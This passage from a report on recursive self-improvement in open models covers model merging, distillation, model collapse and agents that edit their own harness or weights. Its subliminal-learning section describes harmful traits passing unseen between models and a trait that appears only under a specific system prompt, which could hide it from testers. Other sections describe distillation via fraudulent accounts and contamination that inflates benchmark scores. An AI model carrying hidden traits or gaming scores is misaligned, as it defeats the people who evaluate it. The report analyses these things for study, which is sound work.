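| Shopping agent | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| Merge | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |

The merge had the best average score of any method tested, but it lost almost half its maths performance, so the specialist maths model was still the better choice for anyone who needed maths.

In a separate experiment in the same work, Abrantes and colleagues started with random networks of 19,210 parameters and evolved them to classify handwritten digits well, using random mutation to introduce new variation. They left mutation out for language models because random changes don't work well on large networks. Without mutation, merging can only recombine the abilities of the original models, so someone has to do more fine-tuning to add new abilities.

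Evolutionary search also needs more computing power than ordinary merging. Each method in the maths and shopping experiment took four H100s, which are data-centre processors, about a day. *Model Merging* (2026) suggests that this is why such merges are absent from public leaderboards. The requirement is falling, however. *Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) presents a free library that uses quick estimates of each candidate's score, so the search can run on modest hardware.

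### Merging merged models

Recursive improvement needs many rounds, and few researchers have tested more than one. Akiba and colleagues tried a second round by combining their merged model, which had scored 52.0% in maths, with its Japanese parent again, this time interleaving layers from the two models. The maths score rose to 55.2%, but the model grew from 7 to 10 billion parameters and its general Japanese score fell from 70.5 to 66.2.

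In *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024) started with three fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, the best of which averaged 66.28 on three benchmarks. Repeatedly merging the top scorers raised the average to 66.84 in the first generation and 68.72 in the second, but brought no further improvement in the third or fourth. By then the top models were almost identical, so merging them changed little. Hu and colleagues compare this to inbreeding. When they also merged the best model with its least similar relative, the average rose to 69.13 by the fifth generation.

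Three more generations of merging added 0.41 points. Some of that gain may be luck, because Hu and colleagues appear to have chosen the merges using the same three benchmarks on which they reported results. They acknowledge that their method "does not support sustained evolution".

Gilestro ran the most informative test, because the models kept learning between merges. Three lineages started from the same Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters. In each of six generations, every lineage trained on one new skill, such as answering science questions, and reviewed examples of its old ones. The lineages learned the same six skills in different orders, so early on each had something to offer the others. Gilestro compared several rules for merging:

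| Rule | Final accuracy on all six skills |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.796 |
| Merge only when a test shows a benefit | 0.792 |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations back | 0.66 |
| Always merge with another lineage | 0.27 |

Optional merging gave the lineages an early lead of 0.68 to 0.60, but the lead had disappeared by the fifth generation. By the sixth, the lineages were rejecting every proposed merge. Merging helped them learn sooner but did not raise the level they reached.

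The design limited what merging could add, because every lineage eventually trained on every skill. In an open community, no one trains every model on every skill, so a merge could save a contributor months of work. The experiment also used only one small base model and three repetitions. Its worst result came from the rule that forced merges between lineages, under which the models forgot even skills they had practised. That is a reason to doubt that indiscriminate merging would accumulate gains.

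Gilestro traces much of the damage from bad merges to conflicting conventions. If one parent has learned to answer a two-way question with "yes" or "no" and the other with "1" or "2", the merged model must get at least one convention wrong. Such conflicts made individual merges worse, although moving them earlier or later didn't change when the collapse came. Contributors who never talk to each other will often choose different conventions. They could easily check for trouble by asking both parents the same questions, since the parents' rate of disagreement moderately predicted the damage (a rank correlation of 0.45).

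A good experiment on an open community would need many independent contributors, fresh fine-tuning between merges, a hidden test and dozens of generations. None of these experiments has all four. On the available evidence, gains from repeated merging level off within about five generations and can reverse if nobody rejects the failed merges.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Something close to that experiment happened in public, but without the hidden test. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked open models on a fixed set of public benchmarks. People merged high-scoring models and uploaded the results, which others then merged again. In March 2024, Akiba and colleagues wrote that merged models dominated the leaderboard. Hu and colleagues traced the ancestry of one top model along two lines, one of 14 merges and the other of 12. Scores rose quickly and then flattened, with late merges gaining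 about half a point each.

Picking winners on a public test raises scores even when the models don't improve, so rising scores alone don't show that this was a self-improvement loop with no owner. Suppose 1,000 people upload equally good models, each with a 70% chance of answering any of 1,000 questions correctly. By luck alone, the top model will score about 75%. The effect is smaller when the models are related merges, which tend to get the same questions right by luck, and larger when people try many settings and upload only the best result.

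Contamination, where test questions leak into training data, has a similar result. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much it can raise scores. A Qwen model fine-tuned on about 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5 on a set of benchmarks. Replacing some of those examples with the benchmarks' own questions raised the average to 53.3. Using eighty times as much clean data raised it to 61.2, so contamination produced more than half of that improvement without adding any examples. Merging can then pass the memorised answers to the merged model.

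*ConStat* (2024) provides direct evidence that scores at the top of the leaderboard were inflated. It compares a model's score on a benchmark with its performance on similar questions. The three leading 7-billion-parameter models all scored more than 10 percentage points too high on GSM8K and two other benchmarks. The paper suggests that choosing among thousands of models may be the cause, and that merging makes the inflation worse because people often tune merge settings on the benchmarks. According to *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), Hugging Face later replaced the leaderboard's benchmarks after models had saturated some of them.

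Score inflation matters less if it affects all models equally. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared a standard ranking with one based on reworded questions and found a correlation of 0.997. A public leaderboard may therefore still separate strong models from weak ones. It is much less useful for merging, where a generation may gain half a point, because a near-perfect correlation across a whole leaderboard still allows many ranking errors among closely related models. A stable ranking also doesn't show that the field as a whole has improved.

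Benchmark contamination now affects base models too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some could write out complete test questions and answers that were not in the prompt. Marking the leaked questions wrong lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base's average score by 1.5 points and ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's by 16.6. Every model derived from one of these starts with the same advantage, even if its developer did nothing dishonest.

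### Whether merging makes the next improvement easier

For merging to be recursive, a merged model would have to be better than its parents at producing further improvements. In these experiments, people or a fixed algorithm did all the improving. MergeKit made a large but one-time reduction in the work of combining models. The hundredth merge takes about as much work as the first, and Hu and colleagues' evidence suggests that it gains less. Within one base model, this is what Sunehag calls cumulative deepening.

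Merging could still contribute to a recursive loop indirectly. Someone might merge a model that is good at programming with one that is good at running machine-learning experiments, and get a better research agent than either. None of these studies tested a merged model on that kind of work. There may also be better ways to combine the two models. On hard tasks with 7-billion-parameter models, Gilestro found that an averaged merge scored 0.41, the same as the best single specialist. Keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the right one scored 0.50. An open project could build that routing into its harness.

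Sakana AI has done more than most to automate merging, but doesn't seem to count it as recursive self-improvement. The company's announcement of a laboratory devoted to the subject, *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, lists its earlier work in the field. The list includes agents that rewrite their own code and a training method that a language model invented, but not evolutionary merging.

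## Experiments on distillation and training on model output

Unlike merging, distillation works between models with different architectures, because the student learns only from the teacher's output. For example, anyone can train a Qwen model on text generated by a Kimi model.

### Two ways to learn from a teacher

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the student learns to match all of these probabilities. If P(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and Q(v) is the student's, training reduces

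L = Σ P(v) · log [P(v) / Q(v)]

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and training averages L over every position in the text. L is zero when the two models' probabilities match exactly.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher assigns probabilities of 0.90 to Canberra, 0.08 to Sydney and 0.02 to Melbourne, while the student assigns 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. L is then 0.23, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. From this one position, the student learns the right answer and that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne.

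In the second form, the student trains on text that the teacher generated. The training data contains only the token w that the teacher produced, and training reduces −log Q(w). Since w is Canberra 90% of the time and Sydney 8% of the time, the average of this loss over enough text approaches the first loss plus a constant. The student learns the same thing from a noisier signal, so it needs more text.

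The second form works through an ordinary paid interface, because it needs only prompts and the text the model returns. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that the first form is impossible this way, since the interfaces don't expose the right information. It is possible with an open-weight teacher, because anyone running the model can read its probabilities, but the two models should also divide text into the same tokens. *Thoughts on knowledge distillation*, a post on the forum of the open-model developer Nous Research, notes that this greatly limits which models can be paired, although researchers have found ways to translate between vocabularies. Training on text works with any two models, and it is what people usually mean by distillation today.

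### What students gain

After ChatGPT appeared, several groups fine-tuned small open models on its answers and reported that they had nearly matched it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) was an early test of this claim, using models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. The fine-tuned models picked up ChatGPT's style and followed instructions better, which impressed human raters, but they fell short of ChatGPT on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. The paper concluded that companies could protect their lead by pretraining powerful base models.

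Two years later, students were gaining a great deal. Teachers had started to write out long chains of reasoning, and the base models underneath the students had improved. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model to build about 800,000 training examples, then fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on them. Weeks later, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, in *s1* (2025), tried to get a similar effect with only 1,000 examples from one of Google's Gemini models. Both groups tested their students on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition with 30 problems a year:

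| Student | Parameters | Training examples | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 800,000 | 28.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 800,000 | 55.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | 800,000 | 72.6 |
| s1 | 32 billion | 1,000 | 56.7 |

R1 itself scored 79.8. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a long run of reinforcement learning, without using a stronger model's output, and it scored only 47.0. For a small model, training on a stronger model's output worked better than reinforcement learning alone and took far less computing power.

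The s1 model took 26 minutes to train on 16 H100s. It solved 8 of the 30 problems before training and 15 afterwards, or 17 when the software stopped it from finishing too early. Training on all 59,000 examples that Muennighoff and colleagues had collected did about as well as training on the best 1,000. A thousand worked solutions can't contain much mathematics, so they probably taught the model to make fuller use of what it had learned in pretraining, and the weaker base models of 2023 had less to draw on.

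The OpenThoughts project made the whole process public. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build a training dataset, then released one with 1.2 million examples. It contains about 10 billion tokens, according to RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, or roughly a thousand times as much text as Stanford's 2023 Alpaca dataset. A 7-billion-parameter student model trained on it scored 53% on the 2025 AIME, 15 percentage points more than DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

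The best teacher in those experiments was QwQ-32B, an open Alibaba model that is weaker than R1. This helps contributors with little hardware, because QwQ-32B fits on one 32-gigabyte consumer card at four bits per parameter. The pattern seems to have lasted. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on Olmo 3, reports in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the leading fully open projects, including Olmo 3, have struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers. He adds that the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising model.

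By 2026, distillation was usually one early step in a longer process. Developers use a teacher's examples to get a model started on a new kind of task, filter further examples, and then improve the model with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which relies on the model's own attempts and not on the teacher's. Lambert concludes that distillation's share of final performance is shrinking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) cites the company's own experiments and describes the gains from distillation as significant for coding, reasoning and agents' work, but gives no scores.

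### When students become teachers

A self-improvement loop built on distillation needs student models that later serve as teachers, and this already happens. Thinking Machines, an American company, pretrained its Inkling model itself but started fine-tuning it on text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Moonshot's accusers say it trained Kimi models partly on text from Claude and other American models. If that is true of K2.5, Inkling learned indirectly from Claude.

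Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues tested a longer chain in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement dataset, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. Each generation predicted real text less well than the last, a decline known as model collapse. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

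When models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare features of the text disappear first. If one text in 100 uses some unusual construction, a sample of 100 texts has a 37% chance of containing none. A model trained on that sample can't learn the construction, so it will be missing from the model's own output too. Every generation loses something in this way and adds errors of its own.

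In Shumailov and colleagues' main experiment, each synthetic dataset replaced the last, but real developers rarely delete their data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, and the collapse stopped. In a simple statistical model, they could calculate the difference. With replacement, the error after n generations is n times the error of the first. With accumulation, it is at most

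1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first, which never exceeds 1.65. After ten generations, the error has grown tenfold in one case and by about 55% in the other.

Later work has qualified this reply. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that a model trained on accumulated real and synthetic data still does worse than one trained on real data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a stronger negative result, in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and suggests that long chains may need fresh real data in every round. The dispute is partly about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that errors need not grow without limit, while their critics call it collapse if synthetic data does lasting harm.

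An open community mostly accumulates training data rather than replacing it. Wikipedia and old web crawls remain available, and contributors add datasets to hosting sites without removing the earlier ones. Runaway collapse therefore seems unlikely. But avoiding collapse only keeps successive models from getting worse, so improvement has to come from another source.

### What a checker adds

In subjects where a program can check answers, developers can discard the teacher's mistakes before training the student. Unit tests can check code by running it and comparing the result with the expected one, and proof verifiers can check every logical step of a mathematical proof.

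A simple chain of models illustrates the effect. The models attempt 1,000 problems, of which 800 are within their reach and 200 are too hard. The first teacher succeeds on 75% of its attempts at the 800, so it solves 600. Suppose each student's success rate on the 800 is 95% of the share of them for which it saw a correct solution.

Without a checker, the teacher writes one solution to each problem and the student trains on everything. It saw correct solutions to 600 problems, so it solves 570. With a checker, the teacher tries each problem four times and the student trains only on solutions that pass. All four attempts fail on just 0.4% of the 800, so the student saw correct solutions to 797 and solves 757. Each student then teaches the next:

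| Problems solved | First teacher | 1st student | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 600 | 570 | 542 | 464 | 359 |
| Checker, four attempts | 600 | 757 | 760 | 760 | 760 |

The checker turns a steady decline into a gain because it adds information the teacher lacked about which of its attempts were right. But nearly all the gain comes in the first round. No attempt at the 200 hard problems passes, so the students learn nothing about them. To get further, someone has to supply a better teacher, easier problems that lead up to the hard ones, or many more attempts.

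An unreliable checker does the most damage on those hard problems. If it passes one wrong solution in ten, after four attempts at each problem about 69 of the 200 will have at least one wrong solution marked as correct. Unit tests often pass wrong code, but a proof verifier almost never accepts a false proof.

The general point has experimental support. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues studied two tasks, matrix arithmetic and news summarisation, on which models deteriorated when trained on generated data. Selecting the data with a verifier, even an imperfect one, prevented the deterioration.

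Checking the teacher's answers may matter much less in a single round with a strong teacher than in the toy chain. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering their teacher's answers, and none made the student significantly better. Long reasoning that ends in a wrong answer still contains many sound steps, whereas in the toy chain a student learns nothing from a wrong solution. Filtering should matter more when students go on to teach, because each generation passes its mistakes to the next.

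### Traits that pass unnoticed

Even a perfect checker tests only whether answers are right, and a model's output can pass on other traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), told a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained more than numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rest. The new model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. Harmful tendencies passed from one model to another in a similar way.

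The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps explain why. If two networks start from the same weights, a small enough training step towards the teacher's output on any subject can't move the student away from the teacher overall, and usually moves it closer. A long lineage of open models easily meets the condition of shared starting weights, since one Qwen derivative often teaches another.

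Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the effect fragile. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small adapter. A setting called the rank determines the adapter's size. They repeated the experiment with open models and several animals. Wolves appeared in 9% of a Qwen student's answers before training, 50% after training at rank 32, and only 10% at rank 512. When they trained all the weights, the effect vanished. It also weakened when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) differed from the one used in training, and it did not appear in Llama 3.1.

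This is only partly reassuring for an open community. LoRA is popular with hobbyists because it needs little memory. The dependence on the prompt could also hide a trait from testers. One student model that Nief and colleagues had fine-tuned with a ChatGPT system prompt mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers under that prompt and in under 1% with Qwen's own system prompt. The LoRA explanation may not apply to the original result, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

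No one knows whether such a trait would survive ten generations of teaching. Moving to a new base model should interrupt its transmission, much as it interrupts merging. When teacher and student share a base model, contributors can't rely on reading the training data to find out what the student will inherit, so they also need to know which model generated the data.

### How much open models owe to closed teachers

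Much of the evidence on dependence comes from companies with a stake in the answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 150,000 to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, and said that such companies' advances depended "in significant part" on American models. In September, Anthropic reported larger numbers:

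| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory the same month. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as saying that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' strategy. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. By the end of September, OpenAI was accusing Moonshot of distillation on a wide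 scale, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

The accused companies have mostly denied the charge or kept quiet. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment in June. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reported that Huang Zhenxin, the head of Moonshot's enterprise business, denied in July that K3 copied existing models and credited its gains to original architecture. According to the same article, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, accepted that distillation could not account for K3's performance.

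China's commerce ministry also rejected the accusations, saying in a statement that they lacked evidence and that many American companies distil Chinese models. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a post by Moonshot employee Randy Xian mocking the claim that K3 had copied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, since by Xian's count the two models came out 15 days apart. Anthropic had first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before K3. That is still very little time to pretrain a model of K3's size, though it might be enough for some late fine-tuning. Lambert also thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3. But the timing argument doesn't apply to older Claude models, and Anthropic's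 September figures mostly concern its Opus models, which had been available for longer.

The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much a student model learned. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and puts the February total for Moonshot and MiniMax at 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. At the same rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. But some of that use was ordinary help with research and programming, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Conversely, 1,000 well-chosen examples were enough to double a model's AIME score in the s1 experiment.

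Independent researchers tend to estimate less dependence on distillation than the labs do. Interconnects describes DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible and questions whether distillation is crucial even for the heavier users. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that distilled data mainly gives reinforcement learning a starting point, and that developers can manage without one. DeepSeek showed this in 2025 with a version of R1 that learned to reason without examples from a teacher model, although training was less efficient. Beren works at Zyphra, an American AI company that also distils, and so has an interest in this view too. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, adds that Chinese developers keep up partly by later buying, at a steep discount, the tasks and simulated environments that American labs used for reinforcement learning.

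ByteDance reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). This suggests that distillation has some real benefit, but nobody has measured the difference, and ByteDance can afford data and hardware that a start-up can't. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to closed models would be a temporary setback, and that independent labs would suffer most.

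There is no agreed estimate of how much of open models' performance comes from training on closed models' output. To get one, a developer would have to train the same model twice, with and without that output, and publish both scores. A rough estimate may be possible over the next year. Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had cut the data available to distillers by 90–99%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. If other labs achieve similar cuts and open models keep improving at their recent pace, training on closed models' output probably mattered less than the labs believe.

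Hobbyists and academics are in a different position from Moonshot or Alibaba because they already have good open teachers, whose weights and published datasets nobody can withdraw. Losing closed teachers would hurt them most in new areas where open models are weak, such as the research-level physics problems on which Lambert says American labs are far ahead. In those areas, an open community would have to find its first correct solutions without a teacher that could already produce them.

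## Experiments on open systems that improve themselves

In the merging and distillation experiments, people or fixed algorithms chose what to try next. In newer experiments, a language model makes that choice. The model proposes a change to an AI system, software runs and scores the changed system, a rule determines whether to keep the change, and the cycle repeats. The change can be to a harness, a model's weights or a training recipe. Some of these loops use only open-weight models, while others use closed models rented from frontier labs.

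### Rewriting the harness

The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Srikanth and colleagues explain that such systems can use programming scores to estimate an agent's ability to improve itself, because rewriting its own code is a programming task.

Srikanth and colleagues at the start-up Weco AI measured research ability more directly with a system called AIDE². Its inner agent receives a program and a score to raise, such as a small model's accuracy, and edits the program until it has spent a fixed sum of money. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code. The inner agent is shown only public scores, but the outer loop ranks each version on hidden tests, so overfitting the public scores doesn't improve a version's rank. Both agents used closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 for the outer agent and Gemini 3 Flash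 for every version of the inner agent.

AIDE² tried 99 rewrites in eight days and kept seven. Its score on the hidden tests rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years.

Seven successes are weaker evidence than they seem. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculated how many changes such a loop would keep by luck. Suppose no rewrite is really better and every score contains independent random error. The second version tested then has a 1 in 2 chance of getting the highest score so far, the third has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. With 99 rewrites, the expected number kept is

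1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

AIDE² kept seven rewrites in its main run, and two and four in its other two complete runs, an average of 4.3 per run. The formula is only a rough guide, because some rewrites crashed without getting a score and errors on a shared set of tasks aren't independent.

Better evidence comes from four benchmarks that were not used for selection. The final agent matched or beat Weco's human-built agent on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the selection tests, but an earlier version from step 47 beat the final one on two of them. Shorter prompts are a likely source of the gains. The original agent reread its whole history at every step, while the final one read a summary, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, and left more money for further attempts. The final agent also contained a rule for rejecting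 lucky scores, but Srikanth and colleagues found that it had never changed a decision.

### Training on the system's own work

Other loops change the model's weights by training it on its own attempts. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) did this with open models on the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must infer from a few examples how to transform one coloured grid into another. For each puzzle, a model wrote 3,000 Python programs and then made 3,000 revisions. The method also turned failures into training data, because a program that produces the wrong grids for one puzzle is a correct solution to a different puzzle with those grids as its answers.

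Search alone raised the models' scores from 1–2% to 14–26%. Four rounds of training added 10 to 19 percentage points, and further training on the test puzzles, without their answers, added 3 to 5. The best result was 52%. The last stage may have added less because the models no longer had correct answers to learn from.

*Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) gives a clearer example of a self-improvement loop that stops producing gains. Qwen3-14B, an open model, raised its average score on four sets of competition maths problems from 21.4% to 66.4% by training step 30, then slipped to 65.2% by step 50. Its average answer grew from about 3,500 tokens to 15,900 and then 20,100. Much of the improvement may therefore have been a one-time gain from learning to work for longer.

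Frontis-MA1 is an open 35-billion-parameter model for machine-learning engineering, which means writing and testing programs that train other models. Its developers released it with OpenMLE, a set of training tasks and search software. According to *Frontis-MA1*, the model learned to draft a program, improve one, debug one and combine two. The search software then chains these operations for hours.

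The main test was MLE-Bench Lite, a set of past data-science competitions. It allowed 12 hours per task on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Frontis-MA1 won medals in 60.6% of attempts, compared with 39.4% for its base model. With a stronger version of the search software, it reached 71.2%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and close to Kimi K3, which has 80 times as many parameters. The model presumably ran on other hardware, because the tests limited the card to 12 gigabytes of memory and the model's weights alone would fill 17.5 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter.

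On a separate set of scientific tasks, adding the search software without changing the model raised the share of tasks on which the system matched the best known result from 20% to 50%. Replacing the base model with Frontis-MA1 raised it from 50% to 70%. Anyone can download both the search software and Frontis-MA1. But the results cover only one round of model training, which people designed.

Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, completed two rounds. Their method, MASS, uses Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, as worker, judge and planner. Each round has three steps:

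1. For each research task, the model writes a workflow that assigns jobs to several copies of itself and specifies what each must report back.
2. The copies do the task. The model compares the result with its best so far and revises the workflow.
3. The model trains on its best runs without seeing the workflows that produced them, so that it learns to organise the work unprompted.

The training data came from eight tasks in finance, pharmacy and robotics. The first round of fine-tuning took 19 hours on six H100s, not counting the time spent searching for workflows and collecting data. A university group could afford that, but most hobbyists couldn't.

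| Measure | Original model | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the original on three new tasks | n/a | 53.9% | 69.9% |
| Agreement with stronger models when judging work | 73% | 91% | 93% |
| ScienceAgentBench (scientific data analysis) | 28.8 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 35.2 |

The win rates look much better than the benchmark scores. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that results were flat on the two benchmarks where programs check the work. The loop itself ran without a closed model, but GPT-5.5, which is closed, had written its tasks. GPT-5.5 also decided the winners, along with Claude Opus 4.8, so its preferences may have shaped both the tasks and the choice of winners.

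### Editing weights without training

Ordinary training changes a model's billions of weights in small calculated steps. Fan, He and colleagues reported in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) that an open model could improve itself by choosing the changes directly. They gave Qwen3.5-27B its own weights, its marked answers to practice maths problems, and a programming session to inspect and edit the weights. Their software blocked ordinary training. Each session allowed 20 batches of test runs and 200 runs of code, and the most successful sessions took a few hours on one GPU.

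The model withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions. The best of the three edits it submitted raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it had not seen. That edit increased one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type. The original model often repeats itself until it reaches the 16,384-token limit, and in one case it wrote the same sentence 549 times. The edit made such repetition less common, so the model finished more of its answers, but it may not have become better at mathematics.

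Each of the eight sessions in Fan and colleagues' experiment started from the model's original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before it. Because the edits don't accumulate, the experiment is closer to eight attempts at one improvement than to eight rounds of self-improvement, even though Fan and colleagues describe the model's accuracy as only rising over the sessions.

Fan and colleagues also found that smaller models from the same family failed. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, the 4-billion model withdrew edits that had broken it, and the 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its score from 47.5% to zero. They conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but the evidence is thin because each smaller model had one session on its own weights, and the 27-billion model also withdrew its edit in its first session.

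In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) got large improvements from a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Their software forced the model's edits into a valid format, tested each one on practice questions, and kept those that helped. The edited model then wrote the next edit, unlike in Fan and colleagues' experiment. The best runs raised the model's score on GSM8K, the school maths questions, from 11.8% to 62.2%, and on the harder MATH500 from 7.0% to 32.2%. Runs that the researchers had picked in advance as typical gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH500.

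The model showed little sign of understanding its edits. Its full explanation for one was "The cost of one chair is $11", copied from a practice answer. When the software listed the layers in order, 62% of valid edits went to the first layer. Random edits, filtered the same way, did as well as the model's own on GSM8K (32.8% and 31.9% in a comparable test), but produced no improvement on MATH500 with the same budget. Most of the gain on GSM8K therefore seems to have come from the filter. An open community could use this approach because it can easily generate many poor ideas, but only if it can test them reliably.

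### Agents that train other models

*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether an agent can fine-tune a base model without help. The agent gets a base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100, but no starter code or training data. The test uses four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks.

When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best agent scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions of the same models that their developers had fine-tuned, according to *PostTrainBench*. A later version of the paper put the best agent at 27.9%. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 39.0% for its own system, which ran on the open-weight model GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Zhipu:

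| Agent software | Model | Weights | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrainExplorer | GLM-5.2 | Open | 39.0 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 36.2 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 32.9 |
| Claude Code | Kimi K3 | Open | 32.0 |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.2 | Open | 31.7 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | Closed | 27.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | Closed | 19.0 |

The untrained base models score 7.5%. In eight months, agents have gone from closing about a third of the gap between that score and the developers' to closing nearly three-quarters of it. The comparison favours the agents because they train a separate model for each benchmark, while a developer's model has to be good at everything. TrainExplorer's models beat the developers' on calling software functions (92% to 85%) but fell far behind on AIME maths problems (11% to 29%).

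With the same software, the open models did almost as well as Claude Opus 4.8. Better software added 7.3 points to GLM-5.2's score. TrainExplorer gives its agents a library of more than 300 papers on training methods and makes them change one part of the recipe at a time, so they can tell what helped. Agents otherwise tend to pick a familiar method and keep adjusting it. TrainExplorer switched to a different training strategy 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. These gains depend on published human research, which an open community can also use.

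More computing power allows more rounds. In *ImproveAnyTask*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave their system up to three rounds or 24 hours on the equivalent of eight H20 data-centre processors. The system raised an open 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on 13 tasks by 17.5 points.

### When the score rewards cheating

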